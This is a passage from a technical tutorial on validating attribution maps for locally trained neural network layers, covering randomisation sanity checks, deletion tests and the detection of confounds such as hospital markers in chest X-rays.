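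A second test decodes the layer's real activations and compares the result with the original image. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) calls this a recovery check. In brain decoding, it means giving the generator an image's true features instead of features estimated from a brain scan. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that text-guided systems fail this check, producing pictures with a similar meaning but a different appearance. A hidden layer's true activations are always available, but ordinary images make the test too easy, because a decoder can usually get the mark right by inferring it from the diagnosis. Images that break the usual pattern, such as pneumonia scans without the mark and healthy scans with it, make a better test. The layer holds information about the mark if the decoded mark matches what is actually in the corner of the scan. If the mark follows the diagnosis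 instead, the decoder is filling it in.

It is also possible to do without a trained decoder. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the layer's activations match those of the original image:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert a_\ell(x')-a_\ell(x)\rVert^2+\lambda R(x'),$$

where $R$ is a general penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ is its weight. Repeating the search from different starting points gives several reconstructions. Details that differ between them are ones that the layer does not pin down, while details that always return are probably encoded, unless the penalty itself favours them. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes that possibility at the price of noisier pictures. *Readout Representation* (2025) makes this comparison for 64 images and all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19, a standard image classifier,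 by removing the generator and adjusting the pixels directly. Inversion is much slower than decoding (about six seconds per image against five milliseconds in 2015) and needs gradients through the layer. A practical compromise is to explore many dimensions with a decoder and use inversion to confirm the few findings that would lead to retraining the layer.

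## Checking that a map reflects what the layer learned

Before retraining a layer because of what a map shows, an inspector needs evidence that the map depends on what the layer learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and found that some looked strikingly similar. People expect a good classifier to respond to an object's outline, so a map that shows the outline is convincing even if it doesn't depend on training.

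### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The weight test compares a map of the trained network with a map of the same network with random weights. If the maps match, their content comes from the image and the architecture. The label test compares the original network's maps with those of a copy trained on randomly permuted labels. If these match, the maps don't depend on the relationship between images and labels, though they may still reflect general properties of the images.

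Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. For gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. Suppose an image is (1, 1, 0, 0) and a linear readout has trained weights (2, −1, 3, 1) and random weights (−1, 2, 1, −2). The maps are then (2, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 0, 0). Their rank correlation is −1 with signs and 0.78 without, because both maps are zero wherever the image is black. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, so these maps look like digits under almost any weights.

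Goodness maps have a worse version of this problem. Consider a fully connected ReLU layer without biases, whose $d$ units have independent Gaussian weights with spread $\sigma$. The average gradient-times-input score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathbb E\left[x_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\right]=d\,\sigma^2x_i^2.$$

On average, the goodness map of an untrained layer is the image with every pixel squared, and the wider the layer, the closer a single map comes to this average. Keeping the signs of the scores doesn't help, because the average scores are never negative. The difference in goodness between two labels, $\Delta G$, avoids the problem because image pixels have the same average score under either label, so these averages cancel.

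Local training makes both tests cheap, because the inspector can change one layer and keep those below it fixed:

1. Freeze the layers below layer $\ell$, and give layer $\ell$ new random weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
2. If the readout has trained weights of its own, refit it to the new activations.
3. Map the same images with the original layer and the random one, and compare the maps.
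4. Retrain layer $\ell$ on shuffled labels and compare again.

Without step 2, the map could change just because the classifier no longer fits the layer. In step 4, the inspector should record the training accuracy, because a layer that failed to fit the shuffled labels may differ little from a random one. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, which a single layer with a linear readout may be unable to reach. The frozen layers still carry information from the true labels, so testing the whole stack means retraining them as well. A Greedy InfoMax module uses no labels, so a comparable test is to train it with "true" continuations taken from unrelated images.

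### How to judge the difference between maps

A large change under random weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which is the best possible score in the weight test. In the experiments of Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods in the weight test, but much better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

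An inspector can guard against noise by training layer $\ell$ twice from different random initial weights. Maps from the two trained versions should resemble each other much more than either resembles the map from random weights.

Maps can also legitimately stay similar, because if the layers below ignore a pixel, no layer above them can respond to it, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image classifier, and plain areas such as grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant in its maps. The frozen layers have the same effect in the procedure above, for every layer except the first. Comparing maps that stop at the input of layer $\ell$ helps, since these don't pass through the frozen layers.

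The outcome also depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. It also passed the weight test on two chest X-ray tasks in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). In that study, a method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less similar than the average for 50 random pairs of maps from the test set.

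For a specific claim about a layer, a hypothesis test is more informative than overall similarity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a statistic $T$, such as the share of the map that falls in one corner of an X-ray, and computing it for the trained layer and for $B$ randomised versions. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

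With five random versions, $\hat p$ can't fall below 0.17, but with 19 it can reach 0.05. Re-randomising a single layer is fast enough that 99 versions are realistic.

The random versions have to provide a fair comparison. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares each trained network with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. It rejects the simpler method of shuffling values across positions because shuffling destroys all smoothness, so every smooth pattern passes easily. Shuffling the pixels of an attribution map would make the test too easy for the same reason.

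### Maps that favour the object before training

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, give a clear example of how much an untrained network can contribute to a map. They studied small networks that classify handwritten digits, with and without a fixed rule, inspired by Conway's Game of Life, that adjusts each unit according to neighbouring values in the layer's input. They trained the networks end to end, but the results from before training apply equally to local training, because no objective had yet shaped the networks. The table shows how many times stronger the gradient was, per pixel, on the digit than off it. It also gives test accuracy after they replaced digit pixels, or the same number of background pixels, with noise.

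| Network | Digit-to-background ratio, untrained | Ratio, trained | Accuracy, clean | Digit noised | Background noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with the rule | 7.8 | 13.5 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, plain | 12.3 | 3.0 | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected, with the rule | 2.3 | 5.1 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Fully connected, plain | 1.0 | 2.0 | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% |

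In the plain convolutional network, the gradient was twelve times stronger on the digit than elsewhere before training, and training reduced this to three. In the plain fully connected network, whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, the gradient was initially no stronger on the digit. Much of the localisation in the convolutional maps therefore came from the architecture. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) reports a similar effect on photographs. Summing the feature maps of an untrained convolutional network and keeping the positions above the mean located objects surprisingly well.

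A map can also mislead by reflecting a fixed rule instead of the learned weights. This happened in the fully connected network with the rule, where the gradient almost vanished when Cohen and Gilmore blocked its path through the rule. For a convolutional layer, a map that falls on the object is therefore poor evidence of learning, and the useful measure is how the map differs from the untrained layer's.

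### Does the layer beat random features?

The random-feature baseline tests the layer rather than the map. If a classifier does as well on random activations as on trained ones, training has added nothing that the classifier can use.

O'Shea and Rajendran made this comparison with convolutional networks trained on only 5 to 50 images per class. One task was to tell healthy retinas from those with abnormal blood vessels, and the other was to sort children's chest X-rays into normal, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia. They repeated each experiment 50 times. The table gives the average AUC.

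| AUC (%) | Retina, 5 per class | Retina, 50 per class | Retina, 50, on training images | Chest, 5 per class | Chest, 50 per class | Chest, 50, on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Projection | 76.3 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Random features | 63.1 | 73.6 | 99.7 | 67.6 | 72.2 | 98.4 |
| Auxiliary classifiers | 51.1 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Forward-Forward | 52.5 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
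| Backpropagation | 61.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 57.6 | 78.9 | 84.2 |

Auxiliary classifiers and Forward-Forward both did worse than random features on both tasks. Overfitting can't explain this, because they did almost as badly on the training images. A neat pneumonia map from one of these Forward-Forward networks would explain a score that doesn't separate pneumonia from healthy lungs even in the training images. Any lungs visible in the map would have to come from the X-ray and the convolutions.

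These results reflect the setup more than the two methods in general. O'Shea and Rajendran used a low learning rate for the methods trained by gradient descent, and their auxiliary classifiers had fixed random weights. They also give a Forward-Forward loss that applies a sigmoid to the gap between goodness and a threshold of 2. A sigmoid is almost flat far from zero, so at a goodness of 20 its slope is about $10^{-8}$ and training would stall. The usual loss, $\log(1+e^{G-\theta})$, has a slope close to 1 for a negative example with that goodness. With 100 images per class, auxiliary classifiers did beat random features at telling aeroplanes from cars (83.5% to 78.1%).

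The comparison also mixes the effect of the hidden layers with that of the output layers. In the full-data experiments, the random-feature networks needed only one pass over the data, which suggests that their output layers were fitted directly. The other networks learned theirs gradually. One way to avoid this problem is to fit the same kind of linear classifier to the trained layer and to each random version, then compare the classifiers on new images.

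A good score can also mislead when there is no baseline to compare it with. Forward-Forward's AUC of 89.3% on the full ECG dataset doesn't show that training taught its layers anything about heart attacks, because O'Shea and Rajendran report 94.7% for random features on the same task. Even a score that beats the baseline doesn't validate a particular map, since the map may show only what the trained and random layers have in common.

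### Deleting and inserting parts of the image

A deletion test measures whether the highlighted parts affect $s(x)$, the number that the map explains. The inspector removes patches from the highest score down and records $s(x)$ after each step. If the map is faithful, $s$ falls quickly. An insertion test, like the one that Lin and colleagues ran on bone X-rays, instead restores parts of a blurred image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that $s$ should then rise quickly if the map is faithful. Both tests need only the layers up to $\ell$. Removing patches in random order gives a curve for comparison.

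A map that passes a deletion test describes the layer, but the layer may still have learned nothing. In the random ReLU layer described earlier, the average goodness is $d\sigma^2\lVert x\rVert^2/2$. Blacking out the brightest pixels first is therefore the fastest way to lower it on average, so a map that copies the image does very well on the test. The inspector should run the same test on random versions of the layer and use $\Delta G$ where possible.

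Another useful check is whether the test responds to the map's content. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) checks this for a different metric by shuffling or randomising each explanation and scoring it again. Scores also fell steadily as more noise was added. If a scrambled map scores almost as well as the original in a deletion test, the test is measuring something other than the map's content.

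The main difficulty is that removing part of an image produces an image unlike any in the training data. A grey square on a chest X-ray adds four sharp edges not found in lungs, so the change in $s$ combines the loss of the covered tissue with the layer's response to the square. Goodness is especially hard to interpret because training constrains it only for examples like the positive and negative ones. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to avoid sharp edges, but blurring leaves some of the original information in place. The inspector can try several fills, and can cover low-scoring patches of the same size as a control, since covering them creates similar artefacts.

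Even a matched control can leave doubt. In Cohen and Gilmore's plain convolutional network, the gradient was stronger on the digit in every test image, yet noise in the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the digit. The gradient map may be a poor guide to what the network relies on. Another possible explanation is that bright specks on the normally black background look like extra ink, while noise on the digit changes pixels that already vary.

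In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues instead proposed removing the highlighted pixels from all the training and test images, retraining the network, and measuring the loss of accuracy. The new network is then tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. Retraining one local layer takes little compute, but the result describes the new layer, which may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

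### Comparing maps with expert annotations

Another option is to compare a map with regions that an expert has marked. O'Shea and Rajendran did this for 15 ECGs, and the maps they made from Forward Projection layers matched a doctor's markings about as well as Grad-CAM did (an AUC of 0.61 against 0.59). A close match makes a map useful for pointing out disease, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful to the layer, because the layer may rely on something other than the disease the expert marked. If a layer relies on the scanner's mark in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map won't match the radiologist's markings, while a map that only traces the lungs may match them quite well.

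A baseline makes the comparison more informative. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) measured how far maps overlapped with boxes around pneumonia, and how the overlap changed after randomising the weights or labels. Any overlap that remains after randomisation can't be attributed to learning. Planting a known confound, as the next section describes, gives a better reference than an expert's opinion of what the layer should use.

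Fabris and colleagues tried to score explanations of a Forward-Forward network without an expert, by using the digit's own pixels as the correct answer. Their network had two fully connected layers of 500 units and classified MNIST digits. They applied LIME, which divides an image into segments of similar pixels, alters the segments, and estimates how much each one affects the output. They then compared the segments that LIME selected with the digit's ink, using three measures:

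- The F-score combines precision $P$, the share of selected pixels that are ink, with recall $R$, the share of ink that LIME selected, as $2PR/(P+R)$.
- Intersection over union is the overlap score from Network Dissection, the shared area divided by the combined area.
- Adjusted mutual information measures how well membership of one region predicts membership of the other, corrected for chance.

Fabris and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times for each digit and plotted the averages. Scores were high for most correctly classified digits and lower for misclassified ones, whose F-scores also varied more. The digits 2 and 5 had low F-scores even when the network classified them correctly. The standard deviation of the adjusted mutual information was about 0.02, except for the digit 2, where it was about 0.12. They conclude that high scores show that the network uses several features of the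 digit, and that the measures can distinguish correct from incorrect classifications.

The second conclusion fits their results, but the first does not follow. A mask that copied the bright pixels would get a perfect score without any network. LIME's segments also group similar pixels and so tend to follow the digit's outline, which makes some overlap likely whatever the network does. Misclassified digits may score lower just because their shapes are unusual. The three measures also provide less evidence than they appear to, because a mask's F-score can be calculated from its intersection over union (IOU): $F = 2\,\mathrm{IOU}/(1+\mathrm{IOU})$. If LIME selects 150 pixels that include all 100 pixels of a digit, the F-score is 0.80 and the IOU is 0.67.

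In the paper's own Expected Gradients maps, the gaps in a 3 counted in favour of the class, which contradicts the assumption that only ink matters. A LIME mask that correctly included such a gap would score lower for it. Running LIME on the same network with random weights would have shown how much of the overlap came from training.

### Stating in advance what would count against an interpretation

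Most interpretations can survive any single check if the person checking can reinterpret the result. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and that researchers should state which outcomes would support a hypothesis and which would contradict it. They also cite one experiment in which attribution maps did not help people predict a network's behaviour and another in which the maps helped only slightly.

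Suppose that a few maps suggest that a Forward-Forward layer recognises a 7 by its top bar. Before testing this, the inspector can draw 200 new 7s and 200 new 1s at random, choose $\Delta G$ between the labels 7 and 1 as the number to measure, and write down three predictions:

- Erasing the bar lowers $\Delta G$ more than erasing the same amount of ink from the slanted stroke, in at least 80% of the 7s.
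- Adding a bar to the 1s raises $\Delta G$ in at least 80% of them.
- The average drop from erasing the bar is larger in the trained layer than in at least 95 of 99 versions with random weights, which gives $\hat p\le 0.05$.

If erasing the stroke has just as large an effect, the layer probably responds to ink in general, and the interpretation is wrong. If only the second prediction fails, the bar may be necessary but not sufficient. That prediction is the least likely to be affected by unnatural inputs, because a 1 with a bar looks like an ordinary 7. If the random layers show the same drop, the effect is real but training didn't produce it. By contrast, the claim that the layer "responds to the shape of the digit" is too vague to test, because it would fit any of these results.

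## Looking for confounds in a layer

Confounds suit this kind of test well because their predictions are easy to write down before making any maps. An inspector who suspects that a marker in the corner of an X-ray is a confound, for example, knows where it is, what it looks like and which way it should move the readout.

### Testing a known suspect

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the suspects. Tabulate the labels against everything on record about the images, such as hospital, scanner, date and file format. Then look through random images from each class for text, cables, tubes and other things that have nothing to do with what the label means.
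2. Measure how much of the attribution map falls on each suspect, both in the trained layer and in versions of it with random weights.
3. Add the suspect to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and record how the layer's readout changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at every layer, as soon as that layer has finished training.

For step 2, a useful measure is the suspect's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image:

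$$c(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}|m_i|\,\big/\,\sum_i |m_i|}{|S|/d},$$

where $S$ is the set of pixels that the suspect covers, $m_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$, and $d$ is the number of pixels. A value of 1 means that the suspect gets no more than its area would predict.

In an invented example based on the chest X-rays from the first section, a hospital marker covers 2% of the pixels and gets 30% of the attribution for the pneumonia score, so $c=15$. In versions of the layer with random weights, the marker gets 6%, so $c=3$. Training has therefore raised the marker's share fivefold.

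The marker gets more than its share in the random layers partly because it is bright. The average goodness map of a random layer is the squared image, so a pure white marker would get this same 6% if the other pixels had a mean squared brightness of about 0.32. When the local objective uses an auxiliary classifier, the inspector also has to refit that classifier to the random layer, and the refitted classifier may pick out the marker too.

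A large share of the map still doesn't show that the marker changes the readout, since positive and negative scores within it may cancel. So the inspector pastes the marker onto 200 healthy scans, and as a control pastes a plain white rectangle of the same size in the same place. These numbers are also invented:

| Edit | Mean change in pneumonia logit, trained layer | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
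| Marker pasted onto healthy scans | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| White rectangle pasted onto healthy scans | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Marker removed from pneumonia scans | −2.1 | −0.4 |

If the average logits of pneumonia scans and healthy scans differ by 4.0, the marker alone accounts for 60% of that gap. The rectangle moves the logit by only 0.3, so the layer is responding to the marker's pattern and not just to brightness. If the marker had also moved the logit by only 0.3, the inspector should have dropped the suspicion, however striking the map was. Pasting a marker in is usually more reliable than removing one, because a pasted marker looks like a real one.

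Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this kind of edit into a single number, the spurious score. They take images that lack the suspect feature and that the model does not assign to the feature's class, add the feature, and measure the share that switches to that class. They call a model spurious if the score is above 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1. The score can also be computed for a single layer, using the predictions of its own readout. If 130 of the 200 healthy scans switched to pneumonia, the score would be 0.65. The paper uses the two cut-offs to create clearly different groups for an experiment, so a score of 0.65, though below 0.85, is still a good reason to retrain the layer.

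Step 2 doesn't work for suspects that cover the whole image, such as scanner noise or compression, because their share is always 100% and $c$ is always 1. The inspector can go straight to editing, or attribute the output to frequencies instead of pixels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* attributes to frequencies by inserting a cosine transform followed by its inverse. Together they leave the output unchanged, but attribution can stop between them and score each frequency.

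In that paper, Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to a manufacturing defect detector that compares each photograph with stored photographs of intact products. Part of its score came from fine-grained variation in the background. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths away such detail, the detector's F-score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and it missed 26% of defects instead of 4%.

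### Why depth matters

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted confounds in training images to see at what depth in a network they appear. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network end to end on 2,914 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Depending on the run, the feature correlated with the disease was faint noise over the whole image or a small square in either a fixed or a random place. The network learned to rely on these features. When the correlation was perfect, the share of sick patients it detected differed by 99 to 100 percentage points between images that followed the correlation and images that broke it, compared with 2 to 13 points for a network trained on clean images.

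After training, Boland and colleagues fitted a linear classifier at each of several depths and measured its confidence as the average distance of its outputs from 0.5. With the noise, classifiers at the earliest layers were far more confident than those of the clean network. With the squares, the excess confidence appeared mainly in later layers. A later layer may therefore pick up a marker even if the first layer passes every test.

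Local training might change the pattern. The early layers of an end-to-end network only have to produce something useful for later layers, but a first layer with an auxiliary classifier has to predict the label itself, so it may learn to detect a square sooner.

The evidence is weaker for real confounds. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) fitted 17 linear classifiers along the image encoder of MedCLIP, a network trained end to end on X-rays and medical reports. One possible confound was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, which Pedersen and colleagues compare to the late appearance of the planted squares. But it rose for patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, so the late rise may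 only mark the depth at which the disease becomes detectable. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a drain, which is better evidence of a confound.

Pedersen and colleagues also suspected that the scanner was a confound. In a Spanish dataset, confidence in the collapsed-lung task jumped at the third block, as it would for a confound spread over the image. However, the test set had only four positive cases from one of the two scanners, and that scanner's images also carried an "R" in the corner, so the researchers leave open which kind of confound it was. In the drain experiment, they also checked five images that an automatic method had labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three. Checking a sample of the confound annotations by eye is worthwhile before drawing conclusions about a layer.

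A confound can also displace better features. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, with the digit matching the photograph's class in nearly all training images. They trained some blocks of a network on these images and the other blocks on clean ones, and measured errors on clean test images. No single block accounted for all of the lost accuracy. The shallow blocks contributed mostly by encoding the digit, and the deep blocks by losing features of the object. These networks were also trained end to end.

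The same distinction helps the inspector decide what to do about a contaminated layer. Once step 3 confirms that the readout responds to the marker, the inspector can fit a new classifier to the layer's activations, using scans in which the marker is equally common in both classes. If this classifier detects pneumonia about as well as one fitted to a layer trained on cropped images, the layer has kept the information about the disease. If it does much worse, the marker has displaced that information, and the layers above cannot recover it from this layer's output.

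### The label pattern as a suspect

The best-documented confound in a Forward-Forward network comes from the labels that the program writes into the images. Scodellaro and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with two kinds of label. The first gave each class its own wave pattern, as in their digit network, at 30% of the total intensity. The second gave each class its own combination of simple transformations, which changed the shapes in the image. They repeated both versions on CIFAR-100.

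| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward, wave labels | 60.9 | 37.4 |
| Forward-Forward, shape labels | 68.6 | 38.2 |
| Backpropagation | 85.4 | – |

They also measured how well each layer separated positive from negative examples on CIFAR-10. The first layers did about equally well with either kind of label. Deeper layers improved further with shape labels but only a little with wave labels. Class activation maps, made from the weights of a linear classifier, showed a similar difference. For two example photographs, the maps were fairly localised with shape labels but peaked largely at the image borders with wave labels.

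Scodellaro and colleagues conclude that the network used the wave as a shortcut, a solution that relies on a confound. They argue that waves are so much simpler than photographs that the network can tell positive from negative examples by detecting the wave, and that training therefore does little to make the deeper layers learn about objects.

Taken literally, this can't be right. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each of its ten classes, so each wave appears in a tenth of the positive examples. For the negative examples, the program draws one of the nine wrong labels at random. The probability that a negative example carries the wave for class $c$ is then

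$$P(c\mid -)=\sum_{y\neq c}P(y)\cdot\frac19 = 9\cdot\frac1{10}\cdot\frac19=\frac1{10}.$$

Each wave is equally common in positive and negative data, so a layer that responded only to the wave would be right half the time. A layer that responded only to the photograph would also be right half the time, because every photograph appears with both a right and a wrong label. Any layer that is right more often than that must be using a combination of the wave and the photograph.

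A weaker version of the shortcut explanation is still possible. The layer may match the wave with something simple in the photograph, such as the background. Many photographs of aeroplanes have blue sky around the edges, and a layer could easily detect the aeroplane wave on smooth blue without detecting any wings. That would explain why early layers do well, why the maps peak at the borders and why deeper layers add little. If so, the background is the confound, and the remedy is to vary the backgrounds as well as the labels.

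Another possible confound is the zero padding that convolutional layers usually add around the image. It cuts the wave off sharply at the edges and could produce strong activations there for every class. The wave may also be too faint in deeper layers for them to detect which label is present, which would prevent them from comparing the label with the photograph. Slower learning in deeper layers, as in Adamson's experiments, is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the deeper layers did improve with shape labels on the same schedule.

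The CIFAR-100 results also count against the idea that simple patterns are the main problem. The network and the complexity of the photographs were the same, yet the difference between the two kinds of label shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. Those results come from label sets chosen to be as distinct as possible. With randomly chosen sets, waves were ahead by 37.0% to 36.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. But both networks did poorly with 100 classes, so some other limit may be hiding a difference.

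The maps therefore show only that, for two photographs, a classifier fitted to the network's activations took much of its evidence from the borders. They explain that classifier's score, not the goodness that the layers were trained on. They also don't point to the wave in particular, because the wave covers the whole image and there is no obvious reason why a wave detector would rely more on the edges.

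Composite images can help show whether a layer matches the wave to the object or to the background. The inspector combines the centre of a photograph from one class with the border of a photograph from another, adds each of the two waves in turn, and computes $\Delta G$ between the two labels at every layer. If $\Delta G$ favours the class of the border, the layer has matched the wave to the background. If it favours the class of the centre, the layer uses the object, and the peaks at the borders need another explanation, such as padding. To check whether deeper layers still have access to the label, the inspector can train a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict which wave the image contains. If its accuracy drops sharply with depth, the deeper layers failed because they lost the label.

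It is also unclear how local the training was. For their digit network, Scodellaro and colleagues summed the losses of every layer except the first. If no error passed between layers, the first layer had nothing to learn from and kept its random weights. Otherwise, it learned from the losses of later layers. If they trained the CIFAR-10 network the same way, its early layers don't show what a strictly local objective produces.

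The label pattern becomes a confound when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 90% of scans are healthy and 10% show pneumonia. With two classes, the wrong label for a healthy scan is always "pneumonia", so the pneumonia pattern appears in 10% of positive examples and 90% of negative ones. A layer can then be right 90% of the time by treating every "healthy" label as positive and every "pneumonia" label as negative, without using the scan. Deliberately choosing confusing labels for the negative data has a milder version of this effect. If "cat" makes up 15% of the labels in the negative data but 10% in the positive data, an example labelled "cat" is negative 60% of the time. Counting how often each label appears in the positive and negative data takes a minute, and resampling can make the counts match.

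### Confounds in representations learned without labels

Greedy InfoMax modules and autoencoders can also produce representations that group images for the wrong reason. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the effect in several networks trained end to end without class labels. One, PubMedCLIP, learned by matching medical images to their captions. A classifier fitted to its representation detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The test scans came from two collections, and only one of them contained COVID-19 cases. Within that collection, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease. BiLRP maps of pairs of COVID-19 scans explained these errors by showing that much of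 the similarity between the scans came from text-like annotations in both images. Making these maps required no information about where the scans came from.

They then tested three general-purpose networks on photographs. In CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, the similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks came partly from a logo in the corner. On photographs of fish, all three networks focused on the people in the picture. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers fitted to each representation, on the original test images and on images where the artefact no longer helps to identify the class.

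| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish, people in every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Logos substantially hurt only CLIP, which fits its objective, because text in an image often helps identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough to match them. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data.

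For a module trained without labels, the search for confounds should start from the objective. If Greedy InfoMax draws its negative samples from other images, any feature that is constant within an image but differs between images would identify the true continuation. A scanner's noise pattern or an overall tint would qualify. Such a feature could dominate what the module learns even if it were uncorrelated with the diagnosis in the module's training data, and could become a confound only later, when someone fits a classifier to data in which the two are correlated.

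To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in a single early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images did not fall.

### Confounds that nobody suspected

All of this is easier when the inspector knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the inspector doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of three image datasets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs), and trained networks end to end with and without the planted feature. They then compared attribution maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

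| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first two rows show that a map can easily suggest a confound the model doesn't use. Gradient maps fit the tag almost as well for the model that ignores it as for the model that depends on it. On the dog photographs, they even scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). This is why step 2 needs a baseline and step 3 needs an edit.

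The last row covers the case in which the inspector never looks at a tagged image. With guided backpropagation, the two models' maps are too similar for the inspector to tell apart. Gradient maps differ more, but the difference is evidence of a confound only if two normal models would give more similar maps, and with noisy gradients they may not. No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background, even in images that contained it.

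Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the spurious model, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. With each of three kinds of explanation, people who had no warning about confounds gave a median of 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who were warned, the median was still 3 with attribution maps. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user names.

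*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all kinds of explanation reveal unknown confounds, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can contain a trace of the confound that a person overlooks but a statistical measure detects.

A more promising way to find unknown confounds is to start from the layer's mistakes. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a network end to end for one epoch on photographs of birds, in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. They then fitted linear classifiers to the layers. The classifiers on early layers misclassified nearly all the exceptions, such as land birds in front of water, with unusually high confidence. At the last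 layer, the error rate on the exceptions was considerably lower.

A network with auxiliary classifiers already has these early readouts. The inspector can sort a layer's errors by confidence and look through the top few dozen for something they share. Most will be ordinary mistakes, because only about 10% to 20% of the misclassified images in the study by Tiwari and colleagues were exceptions of this kind, though sorting by confidence should raise that share.

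Another sign of a confound is that an unusually early layer can already predict the class. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) gave each layer a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images with the most similar activations. They recorded the earliest layer after which the predicted label no longer changed. For handwritten Japanese characters, this was layer 5 on average. When they added a white patch whose position revealed the class, the average dropped to layer 1, and a Grad-CAM map of that layer highlighted mainly the patch. The network trained with patches correctly classified only about 8% of the original images.

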